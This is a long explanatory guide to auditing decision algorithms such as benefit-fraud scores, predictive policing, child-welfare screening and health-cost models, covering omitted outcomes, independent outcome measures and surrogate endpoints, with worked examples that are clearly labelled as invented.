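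Brown, Davidovic and Hasan (2021), in *The algorithm audit*, use a different table. They list the interests of everyone affected, score the algorithm on 13 features such as accuracy, bias and transparency, then judge how much each feature matters to each interest. For an algorithm that grades essays, bias matters little to a student's interest in privacy but a lot to their interest in fair treatment. If the algorithm scores poorly on a feature that matters a lot to someone, there is likely a problem. They also warn against treating a group such as students as uniform, since the same system can affect its members very differently.

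This second table can miss omitted outcomes because most of its columns describe the algorithm and its data. For example, the loss of a university place because of a wrong grade appears only indirectly, under accuracy or bias. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that direct impacts "do not fit neatly" into their framework. An outcome review works better if it keeps their list of people and interests but uses the columns for things that can happen to someone.

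A reviewer can find the outcomes that were left out by mapping each decision to its later consequences. The map should start with what staff do, not with the score, and should include the choice to do nothing. At each step, the reviewer asks what happens next, to whom, and who would have a record of it. Here is part of such a map for the invented benefit-fraud system.

| Decision in the invented city | First effect | Possible later effect | Who may have a record |
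|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend payment during an investigation | The household loses income | Rent arrears, then eviction | Landlords, housing department, court |
| Demand documents | The claimant has to find and send them | An eligible person gives up the claim | Benefit office, advice charities |
| Declare an overpayment | The claimant owes a debt | An appeal overturns the finding | Appeals tribunal |
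| Move staff to investigations | Fewer staff handle new claims | New claimants wait longer for money | Benefit office |
| Leave a mistaken claim alone | Payments continue | The claimant's eventual debt grows | Possibly nobody |

Every link in the map is a guess until someone tests it. At this stage, the map is meant to find effects that the fraud unit would never come across in its own files.

### A checklist of places to look

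A first draft usually reflects what the organisation already worries about. The following prompts direct attention elsewhere.

- **People refused or never reached.** Rejected applicants, and people who gave up before applying, rarely appear in the data on how a service's users fared. Look for them through charities, complaints and other public services.
- **People wrongly selected.** Follow them from the mistake to its correction. They may lose money, spend weeks proving their case or keep a mark on their file after staff clear them.
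- **Costs moved to another agency.** Find out which office the person turns to next, and ask its staff whether demand has changed.
- **Effects beyond the system's horizon.** Compare the period in the official figures with the time a harm takes to develop.
- **Effects on staff behaviour.** Ask what staff stopped doing to make time for the new work, and whether they still feel able to overrule the score.
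- **Distribution across groups.** Break down every outcome by group, including groups that the law does not protect, such as people without internet access.

### Four outcomes for the invented city

Suppose the reviewer in the invented city uses the map and the checklist to draw up a long list of outcomes, then asks 20 current and former claimants and 20 professionals (caseworkers, housing officers and debt advisers) to rate each one. The table gives the percentage of each group who rated an outcome critical (7 to 9) in the second round. Under the city's simplified rule, an outcome passes if at least 70 per cent of each group rated it critical.

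| Invented candidate outcome | Claimants | Professionals | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful suspensions | 95% | 85% | Keep |
| Rent arrears and evictions after a suspension | 90% | 75% | Keep |
| Waiting time for new claims | 75% | 80% | Keep |
| Eligible people who stop claiming | 80% | 45% | Keep after discussion |
| Overpayment findings overturned on appeal | 85% | 80% | Use to correct the hit rate |
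| Underpayments that nobody finds | 75% | 70% | Leave to another review |
| Distress during an investigation | 75% | 40% | Leave out after discussion |
| Caseworkers' job satisfaction | 20% | 60% | Leave out |

Wrongful suspensions are the most obvious outcome to list, since they more than doubled under the new system. The reviewer also asks how long each suspension lasted, because six weeks without money does much more harm than three days.

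The reviewer keeps rent arrears and evictions on the list because they show what a suspension does to a household and cost the housing department money. The reviewer decides to follow people for 18 months to include later evictions.

Waiting time for new claims affects people who are never scored. The city now carries out 600 more investigations a year. If each takes a caseworker five hours, that is 3,000 hours, or roughly two full-time jobs. Unless the city hired more staff, other work probably slowed down, and new claimants may have no other income while they wait.

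The professionals were initially sceptical about listing eligible people who stop claiming, because many assumed that anyone who drops a claim during a fraud investigation has something to hide. At the consensus meeting, a debt adviser described clients who clearly qualified but could not face the paperwork. The official figures cannot separate these clients from people who did have something to hide. The city counts such a client among the 700 people it cleared, along with people whose payments continued, and its budget records the lapsed claim as a saving. An outcome that the official accounts treat as a success belongs on the list even if it turns out to be rare.

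The reviewer should also give reasons for rejecting outcomes. Findings overturned on appeal are serious, but they mean that some of the 300 "overpayments found" were not overpayments, so the reviewer should subtract them from the official figure. Underpayments matter to claimants, but neither the caseworkers' checks nor the score ever targeted them, and the score has probably not changed how many there are. Job satisfaction failed the rating in both groups.

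Leaving out distress is the most debatable decision. Those at the meeting reasoned that the worst distress comes from losing money or waiting for it, which the other outcomes cover. Some claimants might reasonably object that being treated as a suspect is itself a harm. The reviewer should record that disagreement and keep distress on the published long list. A lack of data would not have justified dropping it, because the city could then remove any harm from the review by choosing not to measure it.

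### Who should have a say

In the first EU assessment, a single carer could comment on the scope and the draft report. *Patient organisations' joint statement on the first Joint Clinical Assessment (JCA) report*, signed by 15 groups, welcomes this but asks for patients to take part before assessors draft the scope. It notes that one person may not represent a whole community, and complains that the report contains little about how the carer's comments affected the choice of outcomes.

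These complaints apply equally to a city. Claimants who are shown a finished list can object to what is on it but may not think of what is missing, so the interviews should come first. Officials should also reply to each suggestion in writing. The panel needs former claimants, whom a city will miss if it recruits only from its current payment records. Food banks and advice charities can help find them.

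The fraud unit should explain how the system works and correct factual errors, much as a drug company supplies information to assessors, but it should not be able to veto outcomes that might embarrass it. Caseworkers should help rate the outcomes because they see effects that claimants can't, such as a backlog building up elsewhere in the office. Claimants and professionals should rate separately so that the larger group can't outvote the smaller. In the example, the outcome "eligible people who stop claiming" would have received 62.5 per cent in a combined vote, and the city would have dropped it without discussion.

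### When to stop

One objection is that such lists have no natural end. An eviction can disrupt a child's schooling, which can affect that child's earnings, and so on. A hostile reviewer could keep adding outcomes to the list until the system failed on one, and a reluctant organisation could use its length as an excuse to measure nothing.

Drug companies raised a similar worry about the EU scheme, and some analyses predicted thirty or more PICOs for a single drug. *Access in all areas?* reports that an official trial exercise produced 13, and the first real assessment had eight. The company still could not answer most of those eight. The shortage of evidence was a bigger problem there than the number of questions, though one drug for a rare disease is a small sample.

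A hostile reviewer who adds many outcomes to an audit raises the risk of a false alarm. If a system has no effect and the reviewer tests 20 unrelated outcomes at the usual 5 per cent threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. With four outcomes it is about 19 per cent. This is a good reason to name a few main outcomes in advance and treat everything else as a lead for further work.

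A reviewer can also set a stopping rule before starting, such as ending the interviews when five in a row produce nothing new. The rule limits the work but cannot prove that the list is complete, and neither can a checklist. ORCAA, an auditing firm led by the data scientist Cathy O'Neil, argues that no universal checklist for algorithms can exist because too much depends on context. The long list should therefore stay public, remain open to additions, and have a date for its next revision. If caseworkers or claimants then report a harm that the list missed, the reviewer can add it openly as a later addition.

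## Choose a measure the system did not shape, and re-score its decisions

The reviewer in the invented city now needs data on four outcomes. The easiest data to get are usually the fraud unit's own, which the system has already influenced. An independent outcome measure is one that nobody used to tune the system and whose recording does not depend on the system's decisions or its operators. With such a measure, a reviewer can check whether the system picked the right people in its past decisions.

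### Four tests for an independent measure

1. Is it separate from the target? A measure fails if developers trained the model on it, or if someone calculates it from the target.
2. Would someone record it whatever the system decided? An overpayment comes to light only if staff investigate the claim, so the hit rate contains nothing about the claims they left alone. Statisticians call this problem selective labels.
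3. Is the person who records it indifferent to the result? A fraud officer with a hit rate to defend has a reason to call a doubtful case an overpayment.
4. Does it track the construct? A claimant's height passes the other three tests and is useless.

Here is how some possible measures do in the invented city.

| Invented measure | Separate from the target? | Recorded regardless? | Recorder indifferent? | Tracks the construct? |
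|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overpayments found by the fraud unit | No | No | No | Partly, as it includes honest mistakes |
| Overpayments found by outside auditors in a random sample of claims | Partly, as it uses the same definition | Yes | Yes | Partly, for the same reason |
| Complaints to the fraud unit | Yes | No, as most come from people under investigation | No | Poorly, as many people never complain |
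| Evictions in court records | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly, as many evictions have other causes |

Almost no measure fully passes all four tests. A reviewer can often make up for a partial failure on the fourth by adding another measure. Failing the second is harder to repair, because the missing outcomes are those of the people the system passed over.

### Arrests and foster placements

Predictive policing software forecasts where crime will happen so that police can patrol there. Suppose two districts each have 100 drug offences a month and every patrol detects one of them. If the forecast sends nine patrols to one district and one to the other, police will make nine arrests in the first and one in the second. Judged by arrests, the forecast will look excellent, although both districts have the same number of offences.

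In *To predict and serve* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac looked for this problem in Oakland, California. They compared police records of drug crime with an estimate of where drug users lived, which they built from a national health survey and a synthetic population matching the city's residents. Two areas with mostly non-white, low-income residents had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them, although estimated drug use was fairly even across the city.

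Lum and Isaac then ran an algorithm published by PredPol, a large vendor, on the police records for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, even though the two groups used drugs at similar rates. In a further simulation, they assumed that targeted patrols found 20 per cent more crime. The algorithm then predicted that a growing share of crime would occur in the places where it had already sent police.

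PredPol replied that it does not forecast drug crime, because police can enforce drug laws selectively, according to Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*. The Markup (2021) points out that Lum and Isaac did not use the company's actual predictions. The study therefore provides little evidence about PredPol's real forecasts, but the company's reply concedes that drug arrests can reflect selective enforcement. Counting more than arrests would not solve the problem. *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, from Lum's research group HRDAG, explains that the Oakland data already included reports that led to no arrest.

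PredPol's founders later judged their own software by arrests. The Markup reports that the founders found about the same arrest rate for people of colour in Los Angeles whether the software or police analysts had chosen the locations. This suggests that the software was no worse than the analysts, but it can't show whether both were sending officers to the wrong streets.

Child welfare has a similar problem. Since 2016, staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. According to *The Devil is in the Details*, an audit by the American Civil Liberties Union, the tool estimates the chance that a child will enter foster care within two years and converts it into a score from 1 to 20. Under the county's rules, staff must investigate if anyone in the household scores 18 or more and a child in the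 report is under 16, unless a supervisor decides otherwise.

Checking the score against foster placements therefore fails the first two tests. Placement is the score's target, and the agency is much less likely to remove a child from a family it never investigates. The ACLU calls this a feedback loop.

The county has a partial defence on the third test. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) describes the target as safety problems "so significant that a judge will order a child to be removed". A judge is more independent than a caseworker, but judges see only the cases that the agency brings to them. The county's web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, now describes the score as the likelihood of "harm" within two years and mentions no change of target. Harm is the construct and court-ordered removal is the proxy, and a reviewer should keep them distinct despite the new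 wording.

### Checking the Allegheny score against hospital injuries

In 2020, researchers led by one of the tool's developers tried a better measure. They matched 47,305 children reported to the county between April 2010 and May 2016 with records from the Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh, then compared the highest-scoring 5 per cent with the lowest-scoring half.

| Children with a hospital visit, per 100 | Highest 5% of scores | Lowest 50% of scores |
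|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 14.5 | 4.9 |
| Injury from abuse | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Suicide attempt or self-harm | 1.0 | 0.1 |

They also checked hospital visits for cancer, which neglect does not cause. If high-scoring children had been more likely to appear in this hospital's records for any reason, they would have had more cancer visits too, but the score was not associated with cancer visits.

Child Welfare Monitor's *Using algorithms in child welfare* (2023), a commentary that supports the tool, considers this result especially important because harm to children is what the developers really wanted to predict. The measure does well on the first three tests. The model's target was foster placement, not injury. The reports predate the tool's launch in August 2016, so its scores could not have influenced what happened to the children. Hospital staff had no stake in whether the score was accurate.

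The fourth test is harder. The tool screens reports of neglect, because state law already requires an investigation when someone alleges abuse. A child who is hungry or has an untreated illness may never be injured. *Prevalence of Injuries Among Medicaid Enrolled Infants* found that 70 per cent of the children had no documented injury before doctors diagnosed maltreatment, so the absence of an injury is weak evidence that a child is safe.

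Most injuries also have nothing to do with maltreatment. *Risk of Maltreatment-Related Injury* (Lee, Gonzalez-Izquierdo and Gilbert, 2012) examined 260,294 hospital admissions of children under five in England for fractures or head or neck injuries. Hospitals had coded only 3.2 per cent of them as related to maltreatment. The abuse codes in Allegheny measure maltreatment more directly, but they depend on a doctor's suspicion, which a family's history might affect.

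The cancer check cannot rule out every difference in how families use hospitals. A family without a regular doctor might take a child to the emergency department for a minor cut, whereas almost any family would take a child with cancer to hospital. Deaths are less affected by this problem, but they are rare. Vaithianathan, Rouland and Putnam-Hornstein, in *Injury and Mortality Among Children Identified as at High Risk of Maltreatment*, used both deaths and injuries to check an earlier model in New Zealand.

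An auditor also learns little from comparing the two ends of the scale about children near the cut-off of 18, where the score is most likely to change a decision. A higher injury rate among high scorers does not show that equal scores mean equal danger. The ACLU notes that the tool's data come mainly from public services, so families who pay for private care leave fewer records. To find out whether the score underestimates danger in those families, an auditor would have to compare them with other families who have the same score.

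### Illness at equal risk scores

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) made this kind of comparison for a commercial algorithm that helps American hospitals choose patients for care management, which offers extra nursing and appointments to people with complex illnesses. The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for the programme and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

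The algorithm used the previous year's insurance claims, excluding race, to predict the next year's medical costs. Its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. Among patients with the top 5 per cent of scores, subsequent costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. An evaluation of how well the algorithm predicted costs would have found almost no racial bias.

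Obermeyer and colleagues then used medical records to ask whether patients with equal scores were equally ill. Formally, the absence of bias requires:

E[H | R, Black] = E[H | R, White]

Black patients were in worse health than White patients with the same risk score. At the 97th percentile of risk, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. At equal scores, Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes, worse kidney function and more anaemia.

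The difference comes from using cost as the target. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients. Every patient in the study had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers to care, such as transport, work and childcare, and to mistrust of doctors or worse treatment by them. An accurate prediction of cost therefore underestimates how ill Black patients are.

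The programme might have made selected patients healthier, in which case the health measures would have failed the second independence test. Obermeyer and colleagues ran several checks to rule out a large effect of this kind.

They then estimated how many places in the programme the bias affected. In a simulation, they took the White patient just above the cut-off and the Black patient just below it, and swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. With the cut-off at the 97th percentile, the share of Black patients among those selected automatically rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

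The simulation behind that figure used the conditions patients turned out to have, which no algorithm knows in advance, and it only moved places from White patients to Black patients. The figure is therefore not a forecast of what a better algorithm would achieve. Obermeyer and colleagues got a more realistic estimate by training three new models in the same way on different labels and testing them on patients left out of the training data.

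| Label used for training | Share of all costs in the top 3% of scores | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label almost doubled the share of Black patients. The health-based model was worse at finding expensive patients but found more of the illness the programme was meant to manage.

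Doctors made the final enrolment decisions, and they corrected only a little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those enrolled. The share would have been 18.3 per cent if patients had been picked at random from those with the same scores, and 26.9 per cent if those with the worst predicted health at each score had been picked.

Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer only after finishing their analysis. The company repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The company and the researchers then replaced cost with an index that combined predicted health and cost. The excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758 conditions, with no change to the rest of the model.

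This is a strong response from a manufacturer, but the 84 per cent reduction is not an independent result. Once health is part of the target, a count of chronic conditions may no longer pass the first test, and an auditor of the revised algorithm would do better to use blood tests. The reduction also came from a trial on existing data, so it does not show that more Black patients got help. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reported that eight large insurers, two hospitals and the Society of Actuaries declined to comment.

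### How to repeat the method

1. Obtain the scores and decisions as they stood at the time, for the unit that staff acted on. In Allegheny, staff see one result for a whole household, but the developers mostly tested predictions for individual children. The ACLU found that the tool sometimes looked less accurate when tested on households.
2. Link everyone the system scored, including people it passed over, to the independent measure for the period after the score.
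3. Check the official target at equal scores for each group. This shows whether a gap in the independent measure comes from the choice of target or from poor prediction of it.
4. Divide people into narrow score bands and compare the independent measure between groups within each band, with confidence intervals. Pay most attention to the bands near the cut-off.
5. Simulate swaps at the cut-off to express the gap as a number of people.
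6. If the data allow, train a new model on a different label, keep everything else the same, and see whom it would select.
7. Compare the actual decisions with both rankings to see whether staff corrected the score.
8. Repeat the check with a measure that has different weaknesses, and with an outcome that the score should not predict, such as cancer in Allegheny.

An outsider without access to the model can still do everything except step 6.

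Suppose the invented city wants to find fraud, not honest mistakes. Of the 1,000 people investigated, 600 have irregular earnings and 400 have steady earnings, and the two groups have similar scores. The fraud unit finds overpayments to 180 people with irregular earnings and 120 with steady earnings, so the hit rate is 30 per cent in both groups. Two retired judges then read all 1,000 files without seeing the scores or the unit's findings. They conclude that 18 people with irregular earnings (3 per cent) and 48 with steady earnings (12 per cent) deliberately misled the city. At similar scores, people with irregular earnings are therefore a quarter as likely to have committed fraud as people with steady earnings.

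Something similar may happen in real systems. Coston (2026) notes in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions used any inaccuracy in a claim as its proxy for fraud, which mixed honest errors with deliberate ones.

### Testing whether a model predicts the wrong outcome

Coston proposes a statistical test for constructs that nobody can observe. The auditor names one or more permitted outcomes, such as law school grades as a sign of academic success, and an impermissible outcome, such as race. Some correlation between them may be unavoidable, so the test checks whether the model predicts the impermissible outcome at least as well as the permitted ones. A model that predicts the permitted outcomes better has discriminant validity, a psychology term meaning that a measure does not capture something it was not meant to.

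With one permitted outcome, the hypotheses are:

H₀: E[L_impermissible] ≤ E[L_permitted]

H₁: E[L_impermissible] > E[L_permitted]

L is the loss, a penalty for inaccurate predictions. The model passes only if the data are strong enough to reject H₀.

The auditor uses a separate part of the data to convert the score into a probability for each outcome, then calculates the loss on each outcome for every person in the test data. If there is one permitted outcome, the auditor applies a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the direction and rank of the differences in loss. If there are several, the auditor ranks the outcomes by loss for each person and averages the rank of the impermissible outcome. They then compare this average with the averages they get after repeatedly shuffling the losses within each person. An auditor who tests several models or impermissible outcomes also applies Holm's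 correction, which sets stricter thresholds to limit false passes.

Coston tried this on a model that predicted first-year law school grades from admission test scores and earlier grades. The permitted outcomes were first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed for gender but failed for race, which was the best-predicted outcome for 91 per cent of people. A version trained to hide race also failed.

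She also tested COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending, on defendants in Broward County, Florida. The permitted outcome was re-arrest within two years. COMPAS failed clearly when the impermissible outcome was being under 25. It narrowly failed for race, with a p-value of 0.0255 against a threshold of 0.025.

Even after the scores are converted, the test can mislead, because a lopsided outcome is easy to predict. In the law school data, 93 per cent of people were white, so a score containing no information would, after conversion, give everyone a 93 per cent chance of being white. Its average log loss, the penalty behind the 91 per cent figure, would be about 0.25. For first-year grades, split evenly at the median, it would be 0.69. A useless score would therefore seem to predict race much better than grades.

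The concern about race still stands, because it is also supported by the AUC, which is unaffected by how common an outcome is. The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random person with the outcome above a random person without it. It was 0.89 for race, 0.76 for passing the bar and 0.63 for first-year grades. The COMPAS result for age is less convincing, since the AUC was 0.69 for being under 25 and 0.70 for re-arrest. Coston warns against relying on raw differences in AUC, which ignore sampling error. An auditor could report both AUC and loss, and compare each loss with the loss from guessing the same value for everyone.

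According to Coston, a failure is inconclusive because the sample may be too small to show a real difference. A pass is necessary but not sufficient, since a model could predict re-arrest better than race does even if re-arrest is a poor measure of crime. The COMPAS data also left out defendants who stayed in jail.

### Clinicians' codes and patients' reports

Sometimes the records already contain two reasonable labels for the same construct. Tonge and Adams (2026), in *Whose Truth Is Ground Truth*, used records of 644,387 adults from a network of American community clinics to train three models of depression. They trained one on clinicians' diagnosis codes, another on patients' answers to the PHQ-9, a nine-question symptom survey, and a third on cases where both agreed. For the patient label they counted only scores of 26 or 27 out of 27. Clinicians had recorded depression for just 44.5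 per cent of the patients with these scores.

The models looked almost equally accurate, with AUCs of 0.62 or 0.63 on new patients, but they relied on different information. The five most important predictors of a clinician's code were being White, having an anxiety diagnosis, being unmarried, smoking and being female. Race was not in the top five for patients' reports, where younger age and blood pressure mattered more. This may be because clinicians are less likely to recognise or record depression in Black patients, as earlier research suggests. A model trained on clinicians' codes could reproduce that pattern and still score well against the codes.

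The comparison is not completely even, because the patient-based model had to identify a much rarer group. Clinicians had diagnosed depression in 19 per cent of patients, but only 1.3 per cent had the extreme survey scores. When Tonge and Adams lowered the survey cut-off to 20, the patient-based model identified 49 per cent of its target group, compared with 33 per cent for the model based on codes. They used single decision trees, a simple method, and none of the models was accurate enough to diagnose anyone, so the finding about labels is more useful to an auditor than the models are.

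### The objection that every measure is a proxy

The auditor may only have exchanged one proxy for another. Hospital injuries are not the same as danger, and patients' survey scores can rise because a physical illness disturbs their sleep. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that health has no single precise measure.

The replacement can be imperfect, but its errors need a different cause from the original measure's, and the auditor needs to work out which way they bias the result. A count of chronic conditions depends on doctors diagnosing them. In the hospital data, Black patients had 4.3 outpatient visits a year and White patients had 4.9, so doctors probably had fewer chances to diagnose Black patients. If so, the count misses more of their illness and the true gap is larger than the reported one. Blood tests depend less on a doctor's judgement, and they showed the same pattern.

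Lum and Isaac defend their use of a national drug survey in a similar way. Some people lie about drug use on health surveys, but they have a much stronger reason to hide it from the police. The survey may also describe Oakland imperfectly, but its errors would have to be enormous to explain a 200-fold difference in arrests.

The objection holds when the replacement measure contains the same error as the original. Convictions don't correct biased arrest data, for example, because courts can convict only people the police have found. The objection also has some merit when two measures pass the tests but disagree, because more data may not settle which is better. A clinic that wants to find people whose depression doctors overlook should prefer patients' reports, while one that wants to forecast demand for treatment under current practice may be better off with the codes.

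## Decide whether an early measure can stand in for the final outcome

A measure can pass all four tests for independence and still produce results too late to inform a decision. The reviewer in the invented city wants to follow households for 18 months after a suspension to count evictions, but officials may have to decide whether to keep the score before then. Deaths and lifetime earnings take far longer to measure, and the organisation may have replaced the model by the time the data are available. Managers who monitor a live system have the same problem.

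Reviewers therefore look for a surrogate endpoint, an early or convenient measure used to predict an effect on the final outcome. Rent arrears after three months might stand in for evictions, just as time spent in an app often stands in for the benefit people get from it. Medicine has used surrogates for decades, and one of its trials shows that even a sensible surrogate can fail badly.

### Drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats

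After a heart attack, many people have extra beats that start in the ventricles, the heart's lower chambers. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) notes that these beats are a risk factor for cardiac death and that doctors often treated them with drugs. Doctors reasoned that the extra beats could degenerate into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that stops the heart from pumping, so a drug that suppressed them ought to prevent sudden deaths (*How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*).

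The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began testing this in June 1987. Its patients had survived a heart attack six days to two years earlier and had at least six extra beats an hour. According to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a registry record, doctors first tried the drugs openly on each patient. Only those who responded entered the randomised trial, where they received either a drug or a placebo. So everyone who got encainide or flecainide in the trial had already responded to drug treatment, as judged by the surrogate.

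The investigators stopped both drugs in April 1989. These are the deaths in the final analysis, after an average of ten months.

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

The death rate was 8.3 per cent on the drugs and 3.5 per cent on placebo, or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Most of the extra deaths came from arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, and Echt and colleagues could not explain the mechanism. In the first two weeks of treatment with a third drug, moricizine, 17 of 665 patients died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 who did not take it.

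The extra beats were a valid warning sign, since patients who had more of them did die more often. But it was a mistake to assume that a drug that removed the beats would also remove the danger. The review *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* warns against the opposite mistake, which doctors made later when they applied the result to heart conditions that CAST never studied. Whether a surrogate works or fails is specific to the treatment and the group of patients.

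### Prentice's criteria

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice gave a strict definition of a surrogate. Write Z for the treatment, S for the surrogate and T for the final outcome. S is a valid surrogate if the treatment affects T when, and only when, it affects S:

P(S | Z) = P(S) if and only if P(T | Z) = P(T)

Statisticians usually check this through four conditions.

1. The treatment changes the surrogate: P(S | Z) ≠ P(S).
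2. The treatment changes the final outcome: P(T | Z) ≠ P(T).
3. The surrogate predicts the final outcome: P(T | S) ≠ P(T).
4. Once the surrogate is known, the treatment adds no further information about the final outcome: P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S).

A correlation between the surrogate and the outcome satisfies only the third condition. The fourth is more demanding because it requires the treatment's whole effect to pass through the surrogate. Webb, Berg and colleagues (2024), in *Considerations for using potential surrogate endpoints in cancer screening trials*, call this essentially impossible to verify. They add that an excellent surrogate for one intervention might be useless for another, because the second may have a side effect that the first lacks.

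Checking the second condition requires having already measured the final outcome in at least one trial, which the surrogate was meant to avoid.

### An invented loan that cuts arrears and raises evictions

In this invented trial, a charity works with 2,000 households whose benefit payments have stopped during a fraud investigation, spread across several cities. It picks half of the households at random and lends each one three months' rent. Repayments start in the fourth month.

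| Invented figures | No loan (1,000 households) | Loan (1,000 households) |
|---|---|---|
| In arrears at three months | 400 | 200 |
| Later evicted, of those in arrears | 240 (60%) | 160 (80%) |
| Later evicted, of those not in arrears | 12 (2%) | 144 (18%) |
| All evictions within 18 months | 252 | 304 |

Arrears predict eviction well in both groups, with a correlation of 0.65 without the loan and 0.54 with it. Yet the loan halves the number of households in arrears and causes 52 more evictions, because it pays the rent for the first three months and then leaves people with a debt on top of their rent. A charity that stopped measuring at three months would have concluded that the loan worked.

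The fourth condition fails here because, among households without arrears, those that had taken the loan were evicted far more often. But the two groups are not fully comparable, because the 800 loan households without arrears include many that would have fallen behind without the money and so were already at higher risk. Grouping households by arrears, which arose after the random draw, undoes part of the randomisation. Only the last row of the table gives a comparison that can be trusted, and calculating it requires the final outcome.

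### Comparing effects across trials

Statisticians can avoid that problem by comparing whole trials instead of individuals. For each past trial they calculate two relative risks, one for the surrogate (RR_S) and one for the final outcome (RR_T), and fit a line:

log RR_T = a + b · log RR_S

If the surrogate is good, the intercept a should be close to zero, so that a treatment with no effect on the surrogate has no effect on the outcome. The slope b converts the effect on the surrogate into the effect on the outcome and need not equal 1. The invented loan would be a single point in the wrong part of the graph, because it halves the risk of arrears (relative risk 0.5) but raises the risk of eviction (relative risk 1.21).

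*Late-Stage Outcomes as Surrogates for Mortality in Cancer Screening Trials* (Rebolj, Brentnall and colleagues, 2025) compared the effect of screening on late-stage cancer diagnoses with its effect on deaths from the same cancer in 57 trials. The correlation between the two effects was 0.91 for lung cancer, 0.79 for breast cancer and 0.58 for bowel cancer.

In two Chinese trials, liver cancer screening cut late-stage diagnoses by almost half, with relative risks of 0.54 in Qidong and 0.53 in Shanghai. But the relative risk of death from liver cancer was 1.01 in Qidong and 0.63 in Shanghai. The confidence intervals overlap, so chance may explain some of the gap, but anyone who had seen only the late-stage figures would have expected the same benefit in both cities.

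Webb and colleagues rank this kind of comparison as the strongest evidence for a surrogate. Peter Sasieni, who co-wrote both that review and the 57-trial analysis, has since become more doubtful. In *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint*, Sasieni, Brentnall and Duffy (2026) simulated screening trials with known true effects. The average correlation across trials was only 0.61 when screening reduced deaths entirely by reducing advanced-stage cancer, and it was still 0.41 when screening reduced advanced cancers but prevented no deaths.

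A useless surrogate can correlate with deaths by chance. If a trial's screened group happens to include fewer people who were going to develop advanced cancer, it will have fewer advanced diagnoses and fewer deaths, whatever the screening does. In these simulations, the fitted line was more informative than the correlation. For a 15 per cent cut in advanced cancer, the confidence interval for the predicted effect on deaths usually excluded zero benefit when the surrogate was valid and included it when the surrogate was not.

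Even a perfect correlation across trials between an early measure and the final outcome can mislead, as Sasieni and colleagues explain with a thought experiment. Suppose several trials of an effective screening test differ only in how many people attend. Attendance will then correlate perfectly with the reduction in deaths. Now suppose everyone attends in a new trial, but the hospitals are so overwhelmed that patients wait months for a diagnosis and no one lives longer.

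They propose testing the causal story in steps instead. Two early checks are whether people with advanced cancer die much more often than people with early cancer, and whether most deaths come from cancers that were advanced at diagnosis. Rent arrears would pass equivalent checks. Without the loan, 60 per cent of households in arrears lost their homes, compared with 2 per cent of the others, and 95 per cent of evictions followed arrears. But these checks use data from people who never received the intervention, so they cannot show what a loan does. The later steps test for that kind of problem, for example by comparing survival between patients whose cancer was found through screening and patients whose cancer was found at the same stage in other ways.

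### What health assessors ask for

England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service on which treatments to fund, grades the evidence for a surrogate in three levels. Longson (2022) lists them from weakest to strongest:

- **Level 3:** a biologically plausible link between the surrogate and the final outcome.
- **Level 2:** a consistent association between them, usually from observational studies.
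- **Level 1:** randomised trials in which the treatment's effect on the surrogate corresponds to its effect on the final outcome.

Before CAST, the case for suppressing extra heartbeats would have reached level 2. Most surrogates in reviews of algorithms are probably at level 2 or 3, because few organisations have run even one randomised trial that measured both the surrogate and the final outcome.

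*Selection of Appropriate Endpoints for the EU JCA and National Assessments* compares the rules in several countries. NICE wants good evidence that the surrogate predicts the final outcome, ideally from a meta-analysis of randomised trials in the same population and type of technology. French assessors accept a surrogate if researchers have established its link to the final outcome in the disease concerned, and German assessors also want the link established for the relevant patients and treatments. Under the EUnetHTA 21 guidelines, the surrogate should be associated with the final outcome both among individuals and across trials. Bauer, Boehme and Knoerzer write in *Surrogate Outcome Validation Within the New EU HTA Guidance Framework* that a company may submit a surrogate in the EU's joint assessments when data on the final outcome are missing or immature.

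In practice, validation is less strict than the guidance recommends. *USE OF SURROGATE ENDPOINTS IN HEALTH TECHNOLOGY ASSESSMENT* (2024), a review of NICE's decisions on cancer drugs, found that the validation of surrogate endpoints varied from one appraisal to the next.

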